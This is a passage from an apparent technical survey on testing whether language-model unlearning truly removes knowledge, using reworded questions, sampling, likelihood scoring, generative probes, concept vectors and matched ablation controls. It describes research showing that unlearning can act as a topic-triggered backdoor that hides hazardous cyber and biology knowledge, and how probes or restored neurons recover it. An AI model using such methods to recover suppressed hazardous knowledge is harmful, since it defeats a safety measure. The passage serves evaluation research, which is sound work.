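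Counting every inference as leakage also sets no natural limit on which facts must be removed. One inference pattern that Wei and colleagues give is that people probably speak the official language of the country they work in. To hide which language someone speaks, a developer might have to remove facts about who employs them or where that employer is located. Counting only strict deductions would mean removing fewer facts, but the model could still make guesses that are nearly always right. Choosing a threshold between these extremes requires judging how certain an inference must be to cause harm.

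The path scores can't show whether the model inferred the answer or remembered it, because they measure whether the supporting facts remain, not whether the model uses them. One could compare the unlearned model with a model trained on the supporting facts but never on the target. If both give the right answer equally often, inference is enough to explain the unlearned model's correct answers.

Another option is to test facts for which the obvious inference is wrong, as it would have been if Lance had been a bookie and the people similar to him had all been burglars. Athletes usually live in the city they play for, so a model that has lost the knowledge of where a Toronto player lives might still infer Toronto. If the player actually lives in Buffalo and the model outputs Buffalo, it didn't infer the answer from the team's name.

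## Tests for knowledge that remains

Researchers can look for a removed concept in a model's answers, internal states or weights. If a test on any of these doesn't find the concept, it may still be there in a form the test didn't detect.

### Rewording the question

A direct question, such as "Which school does Harry Potter attend?", tests only one way of reaching a fact. Unlearning uses a limited set of texts, so a model may learn to avoid "Hogwarts" after some wordings and not after others. Testers can check this by rewording the question or by asking an indirect one, such as where Hermione learned magic. If the model answers a reworded question correctly but not the original, the removal depended on the wording. A correct answer to an indirect question is harder to interpret because the model may have inferred it from related facts. Subgraph tests and ShadowBench examine this possibility.

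*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of this problem at Microsoft Research. Standard tests can suggest that a model has forgotten specific information, but the researchers got different results when they changed the questions and used strategic prompts. They distinguish making information look forgotten from making it resistant to recovery. Passing only the standard test shows at most that the information looks forgotten.

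Reworded questions can also give the answer away. Hong and colleagues checked 284 of the questions that GPT-4 had written for their benchmark and rejected three. One of the three was about which famous monument in India is known as the "Taj Mahal". A model could answer it even with all its knowledge of India removed.

Another approach is to ask the same question many times. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so an answer that is now unlikely may still appear occasionally. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix it*. They used NPO to remove a set of news articles from Llama 2 7B. On short questions about the news, the model's score for including the right keywords fell from 63.7 to 41.3 out of 100, but a score for leakage over 64 sampled answers fell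 only from 96.4 to 90.9.

But sampling 64 answers also gives the model 64 chances to guess. If one right answer is enough to count as a leak, a model that picks at random among ten years will almost certainly name the right one at least once. Some other results suggest that this matters. On questions about invented authors, a model unlearned with RMU scored 96.7 over 64 answers, compared with 84.3 before unlearning. Unlearning can't have added knowledge of the authors, so the higher score may only mean that the answers had become more varied.

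### Letters and full answers

Testers can score a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the usual one, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. In an answer-likelihood test, the tester measures how probable the model finds the full text of each option. For an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and a question $q$, this is

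$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice question about who wrote the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, it might give each answer letter a probability of about 25%, as if it were guessing, but give the text "J. K. Rowling" a probability of 2% and each of the other names less than 0.1%. To answer with the right letter, the model has to compare the options, choose one and produce its label. Unlearning can disrupt any of these steps without removing the link between Harry Potter and Rowling.

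Shone and Dunlap looked for remaining knowledge in the second part of their study, published in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026), they examined 23 publicly available models that had gone through unlearning. They used WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could be useful in a cyberattack. On the standard test, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance, while their general performance had held up. But in 14 of the 23, the correct answer still had the highest likelihood on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

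If all four options were equally plausible as text, a model without the knowledge would rank the correct one first about a quarter of the time. A score above half would then be good evidence that some knowledge remains. But the options may not be equally plausible. Longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Testers can divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, but this can change the ranking. A three-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.125, so it ranks below a one-token answer with a probability of 0.2 by total probability, but above it by the per-token average. An option can also be more likely because its style fits the question. Testers can check whether the options are equally plausible by measuring how likely each one is without the question.

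The count of 14 includes both models that kept just over half of their correct answers and models that may have kept nearly all of them. The other nine may not have lost the knowledge, because an intervention strong enough to disrupt the letters may disrupt the likelihoods too. Infobae also notes that the study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

### Two ways to lose the answer

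Shone and Dunlap also looked inside the models and inferred two mechanisms. The methods that did best on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden change that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger, in this case text about computer security. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text but still fire weakly on other text. The neurons' output adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. RMU plausibly works this way, since it trains the model's internal states on the unwanted topic to resemble random vectors.

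Other methods seem to leave the calculation mostly intact. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO), and TAR (which also trains the model to resist relearning), the model appears to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. These methods also make the model worse on text unrelated to computer security.

In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence than a high likelihood, because it shows that the rest of the network could still produce the answers once those neurons no longer interfered. If this had failed, the knowledge might have been gone, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong neurons.

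The backdoor mechanism also explains how a method can score well on both halves of the usual evaluation, because adding noise only on one topic lowers the scores on that topic and leaves the others unchanged. Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that erased the knowledge might do worse on current tests, because it could also damage knowledge of related topics. If so, developers who choose the method with the best scores may be choosing the one that hides knowledge with the least effect on other topics.

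### What the output layer can hide

If a model works out an answer and then suppresses it, the answer should be readable from its states. Reisizadeh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for how the states can keep information that doesn't appear in the outputs. The argument concerns the last step of the calculation, in which the model multiplies its final state $R$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

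Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities. So if moving the state along some direction $v$ raises every score by the same amount, the output doesn't change, and anything the model encodes along $v$ can't be detected from its answers. The researchers call a direction $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes every token's score by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$.

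Let $S$ be the sensitive content, such as the right answer to a question, and let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for each value of $S$. The position also varies randomly around this average with variance $\tau^2$. If $C$ is the text so far and $Z$ is the next token, the theorem gives two bounds:

$$I(S;R) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right) \qquad\qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \leq \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

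$I$ is mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another. $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out the averages are, and equals their variance if they follow a bell curve. With a variance of 4, $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the state carries at least 1.16 bits about the sensitive content and the next token reveals at most 0.06 bits. The first bound doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so a change to $W$ could bring the second bound to zero without removing anything from the state.

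The theorem shows that information can be hidden in this way, but not that any unlearning method hides it. It also assumes random variation in the state that is independent of the text so far. An ordinary language model has no such variation, because the text so far determines its state. The theorem is best taken as an illustration of how an output layer can ignore part of a state. Only experiments can show how much information is hidden in a particular model.

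### Probes that write text

Linear probes can miss information that a model encodes non-linearly. Reisizadeh and colleagues add that a probe that answers multiple-choice questions may also miss a lot, because unlearning can make the probe fail just by disturbing the ranking of a few tokens at one position.

They used generative probes instead. For each probe, they trained a copy of the unlearned model's output layer on the states of one layer, to produce the answers that the model was supposed to have forgotten. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%. One test question was what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, and the right answer was 2005. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and a version of NPO designed to resist relearning answered 2004, 2000 and 2001. Probes on layer 28, three layers before the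 end, gave 2005 for all three models.

The pattern was similar across most of their tests. On hazardous biology, RMU had seemed to remove more knowledge than the alternatives, with a multiple-choice accuracy of 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Earlier linear probes had also found little of this knowledge in the RMU model's states. But the generative probes recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the other two.

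The comparison between probe and output isn't quite fair. The researchers trained the probes, but not the model's own output layer, on answers from the removed material, so some of the difference may come from what the probes learned. In the set of invented authors, 400 questions cover 20 people, so the training and test questions are often about the same author. A probe could learn an author's nationality or genre from one question and use it to guess the answer to another.

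A probe could also score better on whole news articles just by restoring fluent writing. NPO lowered the overlap between the model's continuation of an article and the real text from 56.3 to 0.3. A fluent model that had never read the article would usually score above 0.3, because any two news stories share common words. The probes recovered far more than the outputs did, but measuring how much of this was memory would require a comparison with a model that had never seen the articles.

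The same researchers then trained a model with PARS, a method that at each stage trains probes to recover the removed content and changes the model to make them fail. This makes later probes of the same kind less informative. After the researchers retrained the PARS model on a small part of the removed news, its overlap with the original articles rose from 0.9 to 26.8, while the NPO model's rose from 0.3 to 41.5. PARS limited recovery more than NPO did, but its low score before retraining did not mean that the articles were unrecoverable.

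### Where the information lies

A probe can also succeed by reading a different concept that usually occurs with the removed one. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* with an imaginary language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, as "goes". Suppose a model's state has one axis for whether the next verb is singular or plural and another for which verb it is. If the first axis is removed, a probe can still use the second to infer whether the verb is singular or plural.

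After a researcher deletes the number axis, a probe can still predict number every time from the remaining axis, which encodes the upcoming verb. That verb axis carries 0.88 bits about number, which is all the information there is, so the researcher would have to delete it too to bring this down to zero. Similarly, a text about Harry Potter is almost always about a school for wizards, so a probe might detect "Harry Potter" from information the model is supposed to keep.

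Guerner and colleagues break this correlation artificially. They divide each state $H$ into a part $H_\parallel$ in the concept's subspace and a part $H_\perp$ at right angles to it. They then pair the two kinds of parts independently, so that "go" occurs with a plural signal as often as "walk" does. They look at which words the model itself predicts from these mixed states, which avoids training a probe.

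If $C$ is the concept and $I_q$ is mutual information measured on the mixed states, two ratios describe how well the division worked:

$$\text{erasure} = 1 - \frac{I_q(C; H_\perp)}{I_q(C; H)} \qquad\qquad \text{encapsulation} = \frac{I_q(C; H_\parallel)}{I_q(C; H)}$$

Erasure is 1 if the complement carries no information about the concept, and encapsulation is 1 if the subspace carries all of it. Suppose the mixed states carry 0.8 bits about number, with 0.1 in the complement and 0.7 in the subspace. Both ratios are then 0.875. If the erasure ratio is low, the model could still use the concept to make predictions after someone deletes the subspace.

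The two ratios are equal here because the two amounts of information add up to the total, which Guerner and colleagues derive as a general result. That result seems to require more than independent parts. If a verb were plural whenever the two parts had the same sign and singular otherwise, each part alone could give no information about the verb's number, while both together would determine it. A test of the complement alone would then find nothing, even though the complement held half of what was needed. A researcher can guard against this by measuring the total separately.

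LEACE found a single dimension that held a large share of the information about whether an English verb is singular or plural, and removing it left other information relatively intact. The researchers could control whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs by changing the state along that dimension, but they could not do the same for grammatical gender in French. Harry Potter is a much broader concept than verb number, and it would be surprising if a one-dimensional subspace captured it.

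This measure can disagree with a probe even if both are accurate. Information along a direction that the output layer doesn't use has no effect on the model's predictions, so it doesn't count towards either ratio. But a new output layer could learn to use it. A high erasure ratio is therefore evidence about what the model currently uses, but only weak evidence about what an attacker with the weights could recover. The mixed states are also artificial, and a model may respond to them in ways it never would to states from real text.

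### Looking at the weights

Tests of a model's hidden states depend on the prompts researchers choose, but researchers can examine its weights without any prompts. Hong and colleagues built the ConceptVectors benchmark to test weights this way, using vectors that each encode a single concept, like the one for Harry Potter. If that vector still promotes "Hogwarts" and "wand" after unlearning, the model retains one of the parts it used to recall Harry Potter.

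To find these vectors in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, the researchers first discarded the 30% of candidate vectors in each layer that looked least promising. GPT-4 then rated how clearly the 200 highest-scoring tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept, and the researchers reviewed the best candidates by hand. They used only middle and later layers because vectors in early layers tended to be general or grammatical, such as one for plural verbs.

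A vector might promote a concept's words without affecting the model's answers. To rule this out, the researchers added random noise to each vector and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the noise greatly changed the answers about its concept and left the answers about the other five similar. In Llama, 105 of 130 candidates passed, and in OLMo, 180 of 245 did, for a total of 285.

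The table adds OLMo and the editing method MEMIT to the Llama results described earlier. Word overlap compares a vector's top words before and after the removal. Answer similarity, shown only for Llama, compares the wording of the model's answers before and after. On both measures, 1 means no change. One version of MEMIT overwrites each fact with a meaningless answer, and the other keeps the right answer from standing out in the model's intermediate predictions.

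| Method | Word overlap, Llama | Word overlap, OLMo | Answers on the concept | Answers on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.969 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, meaningless answer | 0.725 | 0.778 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, intermediate predictions | 0.813 | 0.592 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Direct damage to the vector | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

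An overlap of 0.98 means about 198 of the 200 top words stayed the same, so fine-tuning barely changed these vectors. MEMIT, which edits the MLP weights directly, changed them more, but usually about three quarters or more of the top words still stayed the same.

The amount a vector changes is a poor measure of how much about the concept the model can still output. Direct damage destroyed the vector's vocabulary but changed the answers about the concept less than any other method. In Llama, the version of MEMIT that changed the vectors less changed the answers more. The answer scores are also limited because they measure wording rather than correctness. Gradient difference changed answers about other concepts almost as much as answers about its target, so part of its apparent success could be a general change in how the model writes.

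Small changes to many weights can also have a large combined effect. Gradient difference moved the average concept vector in Llama by only 0.005. If it moved every MLP vector that far, the total change, measured over all of them together, would be about 3.0, compared with 6.4 for the one vector that direct damage moved. The model may also be unable to use an intact vector easily, because other weights determine when its neuron fires, although a little retraining might reconnect it.

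Hong and colleagues measured how strongly the neurons fired for ten concepts in Llama. On ordinary questions, the average was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference and 1.42 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model to write about a different concept. Several kinds of adversarial prompt raised these averages, one of them to 3.58, 3.14 and 2.16 respectively, while another kind lowered all three. The researchers conclude that unlearning suppresses the knowledge and that adversarial prompts overcome the suppression, but the increase is not specific to unlearned models, since it also occurred in the original.

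Damaging the vectors gives better evidence that they matter. After direct damage for the same ten concepts in Llama, the model's answers to adversarial prompts had a similarity below 0.05 to its original answers, while answers on other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. When fine-tuning preserved the other concepts equally well, the target was much easier to recover. But the ConceptVectors benchmark contains only concepts for which researchers could find an influential vector, so direct damage should do unusually well on it. A concept spread thinly over hundreds of neurons might have no such vector, and the benchmark couldn't be used to test whether it was gone.

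Researchers can hope to read all the weights of a very small network, though nobody can yet do this for a language model. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) trains two-layer networks on logical formulas and treats each clause as a concept. For instance, a formula might be true if inputs 1 and 2 are both on, or if inputs 3 and 4 are. Some neurons visibly encode particular clauses, and others suppress false positives. After the network unlearns one clause, a researcher can inspect the weights to see whether that clause is still there and whether the others are intact.

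Deeb and Roger's retraining test checks the weights for surviving facts without requiring anyone to interpret the weights, but it doesn't show where those facts were stored. The table compares it with the other tests.

| Test | What it detects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Answers that the model still gives when asked plainly | Another wording may bring out knowledge that this one misses |
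| Reworded or indirect questions | Knowledge that the model reaches through other wordings or related facts | The question may contain a hint, or the model may infer the answer |
| Many sampled answers | Answers that the model gives only occasionally | Many attempts give many chances to guess correctly |
| Multiple choice by letter | The ability to pick out the right option | The model may prefer the right answer but fail to choose its letter |
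| Likelihood of full answers | A preference for the text of the right answer | Length, style or plausibility can favour an option |
| Linear probes | Information that a simple classifier can read from the states | They miss non-linear information and may read a correlated concept |
| Generative probes | Content that a new output layer can turn into text | Training may teach the probe related facts or restore fluency |
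| Erasure and encapsulation ratios | How the information behind the model's own predictions divides between a subspace and the rest | They ignore information that the output layer doesn't use, and they rely on artificial states |
| Concept vectors | Whether known neurons still promote the concept's words | Other weights may hold the concept, and an intact vector may no longer fire |
| Restoring neurons | Whether changes to particular neurons block the answers | A failure may mean that researchers restored the wrong neurons |
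| Retraining on other facts | Removed facts that return without anyone teaching them again | Facts hidden separately may not return, and related facts may give the answers away |

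## Telling distributed knowledge from noise

Suppose a model correctly answers 34 of 100 four-choice questions about Harry Potter after researchers try to remove that concept. Part of the concept may have survived in places the removal missed, but the score could also have other causes. Researchers need a control for each of these, which is a comparison whose result would be different if that cause had affected the score.

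| Other explanation | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time | Compare the score with the range of scores that guessing gives |
| Clues in the question | The wording, or a set of implausible wrong options, points to the answer | Give the same questions to a model that never learned the concept |
| General knowledge | Familiarity with fantasy novels makes some answers easy to guess | Train the comparison model on everything except the concept |
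| SAE errors | An SAE's imperfect copy of a state changes the answers before anyone deletes a feature | Run the SAE without deleting anything, or add its error back |
| General damage | The removal disrupts the model broadly, and it gives wrong but related answers | Delete unrelated parts of the same size and activity, and ask unrelated questions |
| A probe that learned the task | The probe picks up the answers from its own training examples | Train the same probe on scrambled labels, or on the states of a model that never learned the concept |

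### 34 right answers out of 100

If the model is guessing, it has a probability of $p = 0.25$ of getting each question right. Over $n = 100$ questions, the expected score and its standard deviation are

$$np = 25 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{18.75} \approx 4.33$$

A score of 34 is 9 points, or about two standard deviations, above the score expected from guessing. A guessing model would score 34 or more about 2.8% of the time. If a researcher picked Harry Potter in advance and tested nothing else, this would be modest evidence that some knowledge of it remained.

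A score of 34 is much weaker evidence if the researcher tested 200 concepts and Harry Potter stood out. Even if the model knew nothing about any of them, five or six would score 34 or more on average, and the probability that at least one would is over 99%. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. The threshold for each concept drops from 5% to 0.025%, which takes 42 right answers to meet. Another remedy is to write new questions for the concepts that scored well, since a concept that reached 34 by luck has only a 2.8% chance of doing it again.

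The scores could still be strong evidence about the 200 concepts as a group. If the average score were 34 out of 100, the model would have answered 6,800 of the 20,000 questions correctly. Guessing would give about 5,000 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 61. The difference is too large to be chance, but clues in the questions could explain it.

All of this assumes the questions are independent, but questions about a single concept often aren't. Suppose they come in 20 groups of five, and a model that gets one question in a group right gets the whole group right. The standard deviation then rises to 9.68, so a score of 34 is less than one standard deviation above 25.

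The problem grows when researchers search through SAE features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tests 24,576 features to find ones that distinguish GPT-2's failures from its successes on one task. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,230 would pass by chance. The study uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, under which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24,576, the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on until one fails. A more lenient correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, yields more findings but allows a fixed share of them to be false. The study avoids it because a person later interprets each significant feature by hand, and could easily come up with a plausible explanation for a false one.

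*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) aims to keep false findings to at most 10% of the features it selects. It compares each feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that resembles the feature statistically but has no connection of its own to the task, and keeps the 129 features that clearly beat their copies. The 10% limit applies to the average over many repeated studies, so the share of false findings in one study could be higher. That is acceptable for deciding which features to examine next, but a claim that one particular concept survived removal needs a stricter test.

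### A model that never learned the concept

A score of 25% is the right baseline only if all four options look equally plausible to a model without the knowledge. If a question asks which sport Harry plays and the options are Quidditch, tennis, football and golf, a model with no knowledge of Quidditch might pick it because it is the odd one out.

Suppose a model trained on the same data without anything about Harry Potter gets 31 of the 100 questions right. The unlearned model, with 34 right, is only 3 points ahead, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 6.6 points because both scores vary. Its score is then no evidence of remaining knowledge. The baseline can also be lower than 25%. If the wrong options are tempting and the comparison model gets only 18 right, the unlearned model is 16 points ahead, or about 2.6 standard deviations.

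*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) describes a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data as the common gold standard for unlearning. Two such models can differ, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares each unlearned model with a population of retrained ones. Methods that looked successful from the model's answers often left internal states unlike those of the retrained models. The difference may come from surviving knowledge or from other changes the unlearning method made to those states.

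Even a retrained model is an imperfect baseline. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that the retained data may contain information correlated with the removed data, as film reviews do when the Harry Potter novels are removed. Using independent facts, as Deeb and Roger did, reduces this problem. The baseline also depends on how researchers retrain the model.

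The same study measures how well an attacker can tell whether a model saw particular examples in training. It takes each model's distance from chance before averaging, so that scores above and below chance don't cancel out. This matters for exam questions too. If two versions of a model score 10% and 40% on 100 four-option questions, their average is 25%, which looks like guessing. But a score of 10 out of 100 is 3.5 standard deviations below chance. Unless the wrong options were unusually tempting, a model that avoids the right answer this consistently must have some information about what it is.

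Probes need a similar baseline. A large enough probe can memorize its training examples and may then do well on similar test examples. To measure this, researchers can give each word a random label, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same probe to predict it. The score shows how much the probe can learn without the concept. Researchers can also run the whole procedure on a model with random weights. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites work by Heap and colleagues in which common measures of SAE quality were similar for trained and randomly initialized models.

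Even a probe that passes these checks may detect information that the model never uses, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction*. Researchers therefore also have to intervene on the model.

### Chosen features against random ones

Deleting almost any part of a model has some effect, so an intervention needs a matched control that deletes unrelated parts equal in number, size and activity. If the control does as much harm, the result doesn't show that the chosen parts hold the concept.

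Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used a control of this kind when looking for features that detect bad grammar. Their test sentences came in pairs that differ in one word, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and covered 13 types of grammatical error. In six models, they found the SAE features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and set them to zero. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of random features. If the chosen features detect errors, zeroing them should raise the probability the model gives to ungrammatical sentences without changing the probability it gives to grammatical ones.

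The table shows the average change in a sentence's log-likelihood for three types of error in GPT-2.

| Type of error | Ungrammatical, chosen features | Ungrammatical, random features | Grammatical, chosen features | Grammatical, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb ("cats sleeps") | +0.263 | −0.021 | +0.229 | −0.022 |
| Determiner and noun ("these book") | +0.185 | +0.025 | +0.046 | +0.018 |
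| Question word and gap | +0.594 | +0.048 | +0.204 | +0.037 |

The subject–verb features seem to influence how likely the model finds any sentence of this kind, whether or not it is grammatical. Deleting them made the ungrammatical sentences about 30% more likely, while deleting random features had almost no effect. Deleting the subject–verb features also made the grammatical sentences about 26% more likely. With only the ungrammatical sentences, the features would have looked like error detectors.

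Hardy and Padó counted a type of error as confirmed only if the deletion met three criteria in the same layer. It had to help ungrammatical sentences more than the random deletion did, leave grammatical sentences nearly unchanged, and help ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. They used a significance threshold of 0.00025 to allow for the many tests. Depending on the model, 6 to 13 of the 13 types met the first criterion, but most cases failed the second. Only one type met all three, and only in GPT-2. Even this is uncertain, because the paper's detailed GPT-2 results don't include this case, although they are supposed to use the layer that meets the most criteria for each type.

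The requirement to favour ungrammatical sentences was stricter than it needed to be. After the deletion, the model had to find ungrammatical sentences more likely than grammatical ones. The determiner features failed because GPT-2 still preferred the grammatical sentences, although the deletion had helped the ungrammatical ones four times as much. A fairer measure compares the changes:

$$\text{selective effect} = \left(\Delta_{\text{bad}} - \Delta_{\text{good}}\right)_{\text{chosen}} - \left(\Delta_{\text{bad}} - \Delta_{\text{good}}\right)_{\text{random}}$$

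Here $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ are the changes for ungrammatical and grammatical sentences. The result is 0.03 for subjects and verbs but 0.38 for question words, so some of the features were partly selective. Hardy and Padó suggest that the relevant features may be spread across several layers, in which case deleting them from one layer at a time would miss much of the effect.

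Their random sets matched the chosen ones only in number, so zeroing the chosen features may have removed more because those features were more active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used a closer match. They looked for features that help Gemma 2 2B follow patterns in a prompt, such as copying the word that came after an earlier sequence. For each of four tasks, they picked the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples, with a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. They then deleted each set and compared the result with deleting 20 random sets of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly.

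The table gives accuracy for one of the three SAE designs they tested. Accuracy before the deletion was 100%, because they used only examples the model had answered correctly. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the 20 random sets.

| Task | Features deleted | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7 ± 1.1% |
| Matching groups of words to labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6 ± 4.0% |
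| Applying rules about invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7 ± 1.8% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2 ± 0.6% |

On the word-matching task, deleting nine chosen features lowered accuracy by 81.6 points, while deleting random sets of nine similar features lowered it by 6.4 points on average. The difference is about 19 times the standard deviation across the random sets. Deleting the chosen features lowered accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, although in one combination accuracy was still 95.7%, compared with 98.3% after deleting random features.

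This is strong evidence that the sets matter for their tasks, but it doesn't show that every feature in a set is necessary, as Hoang and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike Hardy and Padó's comparison, this one also doesn't include a measurement on material that the deletion should leave alone. It would give the same numbers if the model needed the features for many other tasks too.

### The error an SAE adds

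An SAE never copies a model's states perfectly, so replacing a state with the SAE's copy can change an answer even if nobody deletes a feature. If accuracy falls from 100% to 88% when the SAE runs with all its features, and to 80% when it runs without the Harry Potter features, removing those features accounts for 8 of the 20 points lost.

Hardy and Padó dealt with this by running the SAE in every condition, including the one without deletions. In their accuracy tests, Hoang and colleagues instead put back whatever the SAE had missed:

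$$\mathbf{h}' = D(\mathbf{z}') + \left(\mathbf{h} - D(\mathbf{z})\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original state, $\mathbf{z}$ the feature values, $\mathbf{z}'$ the values after the deletion, and $D$ the part of the SAE that turns feature values back into a state. The term in brackets is the SAE's error. Without a deletion, $\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z}$ and the state does not change.

Restoring the SAE's error isolates the effect of the chosen features, but it can weaken a removal. The error contains everything the SAE failed to capture, which may include part of the concept. If a model still recognizes Harry Potter after such a deletion, the restored error may contain some of that knowledge. One could check by repeating the deletion without the error and comparing the result with that of an unedited SAE.

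### How good the control has to be

Deleting the same number of features can remove very different amounts of activity. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds each random set by adding features until their combined contribution to the model's state is as large as that of the chosen set. Any remaining difference between the effects of deleting the two sets then comes from which features the researchers deleted, not from how much activity they removed.

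The random sets also need to come from the same layers as the heads being tested. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) searched GPT-2's 144 attention heads for those that help it complete a repeated sequence of words. Four of the five most important heads were in the first two layers, where deleting any head might do more damage than elsewhere. Huang therefore compared the five with 1,000 random sets from the whole model and 1,000 from the same layers. Huang deleted the heads in each set one at a time and averaged the drop in the log-probability of the right answer. The average drop was 0.412 for the five heads, 0.029 for the random sets from the whole model and 0.051 for those from the same layers. None of the 2,000 random sets reached 0.412.

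Huang chose the heads on 100 examples and measured their effect on another 100. Using the same examples for both steps would have unfairly favored the five heads, because the highest scores in any ranking are partly luck.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much harm as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 1,000 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.001. With 20 it is 0.048, so Hoang and colleagues' evidence depends more on the size of the gap than on the number of sets. Meeting the 0.025% threshold for 200 concepts in this way would take at least 3,999 random sets for each concept. Some studies use far fewer. *DV-Lens* (2026) reports success rates of 30.82% for its chosen edits to a model's weights and 3.13% for matched random edits. It acknowledges drawing only one random set for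 each setting, which leaves the variation in the 3.13% unknown. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages over ten random sets but lets them include the components under study, which can understate how much those components differ from random ones.

Matched controls didn't settle whether Huang's five heads were specific to copying. Deleting them also made the model worse at arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks was only slightly larger than for random heads ($p = 0.078$). The evidence for specificity was even weaker in a larger run that Huang had committed to beforehand ($p = 0.274$). The heads may do something more general.

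Accuracy would not have shown any of this. GPT-2 got none of the arithmetic questions right before the deletion, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Its accuracy on copying was 99.5%, but it could have become much less confident without changing an answer. Checks for collateral damage have the same problem. If a model could barely answer questions about a little-known boarding-school novel before Harry Potter was removed, its score on those questions can't show that the removal did harm.

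Controls don't help if the code deletes the wrong thing. Huang started from an existing program that was supposed to switch off one attention head but instead set part of the attention layer's output to zero, after the layer had mixed the contributions of all its heads. The resulting effects were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct version ($r = 0.057$), and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

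Another mistake is to assume that a feature's name describes its effect, since researchers usually name features after the text that activates them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how often the name describes both. It links each feature in two small Pythia models to the next token that is most overrepresented where the feature is active. It then deletes the feature on different text and checks whether the model gets worse at predicting that token in particular. The model did so for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of equally active features tested on the same tokens. The names are therefore informative, but more than half of the named features showed no such effect, though some may have had one too small for the test to detect.

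### Neighbours, amounts and seeds

Researchers can also check whether the results have a pattern, since noise should have none. For example, wrong answers may cluster among related concepts. Suppose the model that got 34 questions right got the other 66 wrong, and one of the three wrong options in each question was a close neighbour of the right answer, such as another wizard from the novels. Random errors would land on the neighbour 22 times on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. If the model chose the neighbour 40 times, its errors would clearly not be random.

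Wrong answers that are closely related to the right one show that the model still connects the question to the right area, but not that the missing fact survives. Damage alone can produce specific wrong answers, as in Hinton and colleagues' network, and a model that is guessing may choose a related answer just because it is the most plausible option. The number of these errors is more informative when compared with the number from a model that never learned the concept and the number after a matched random deletion. Wang and Reid's lens experiments included a similar control, in which removing an unrelated word never changed an answer. Researchers also have to list the related answers beforehand, because almost any wrong answer looks related to the right one in hindsight.

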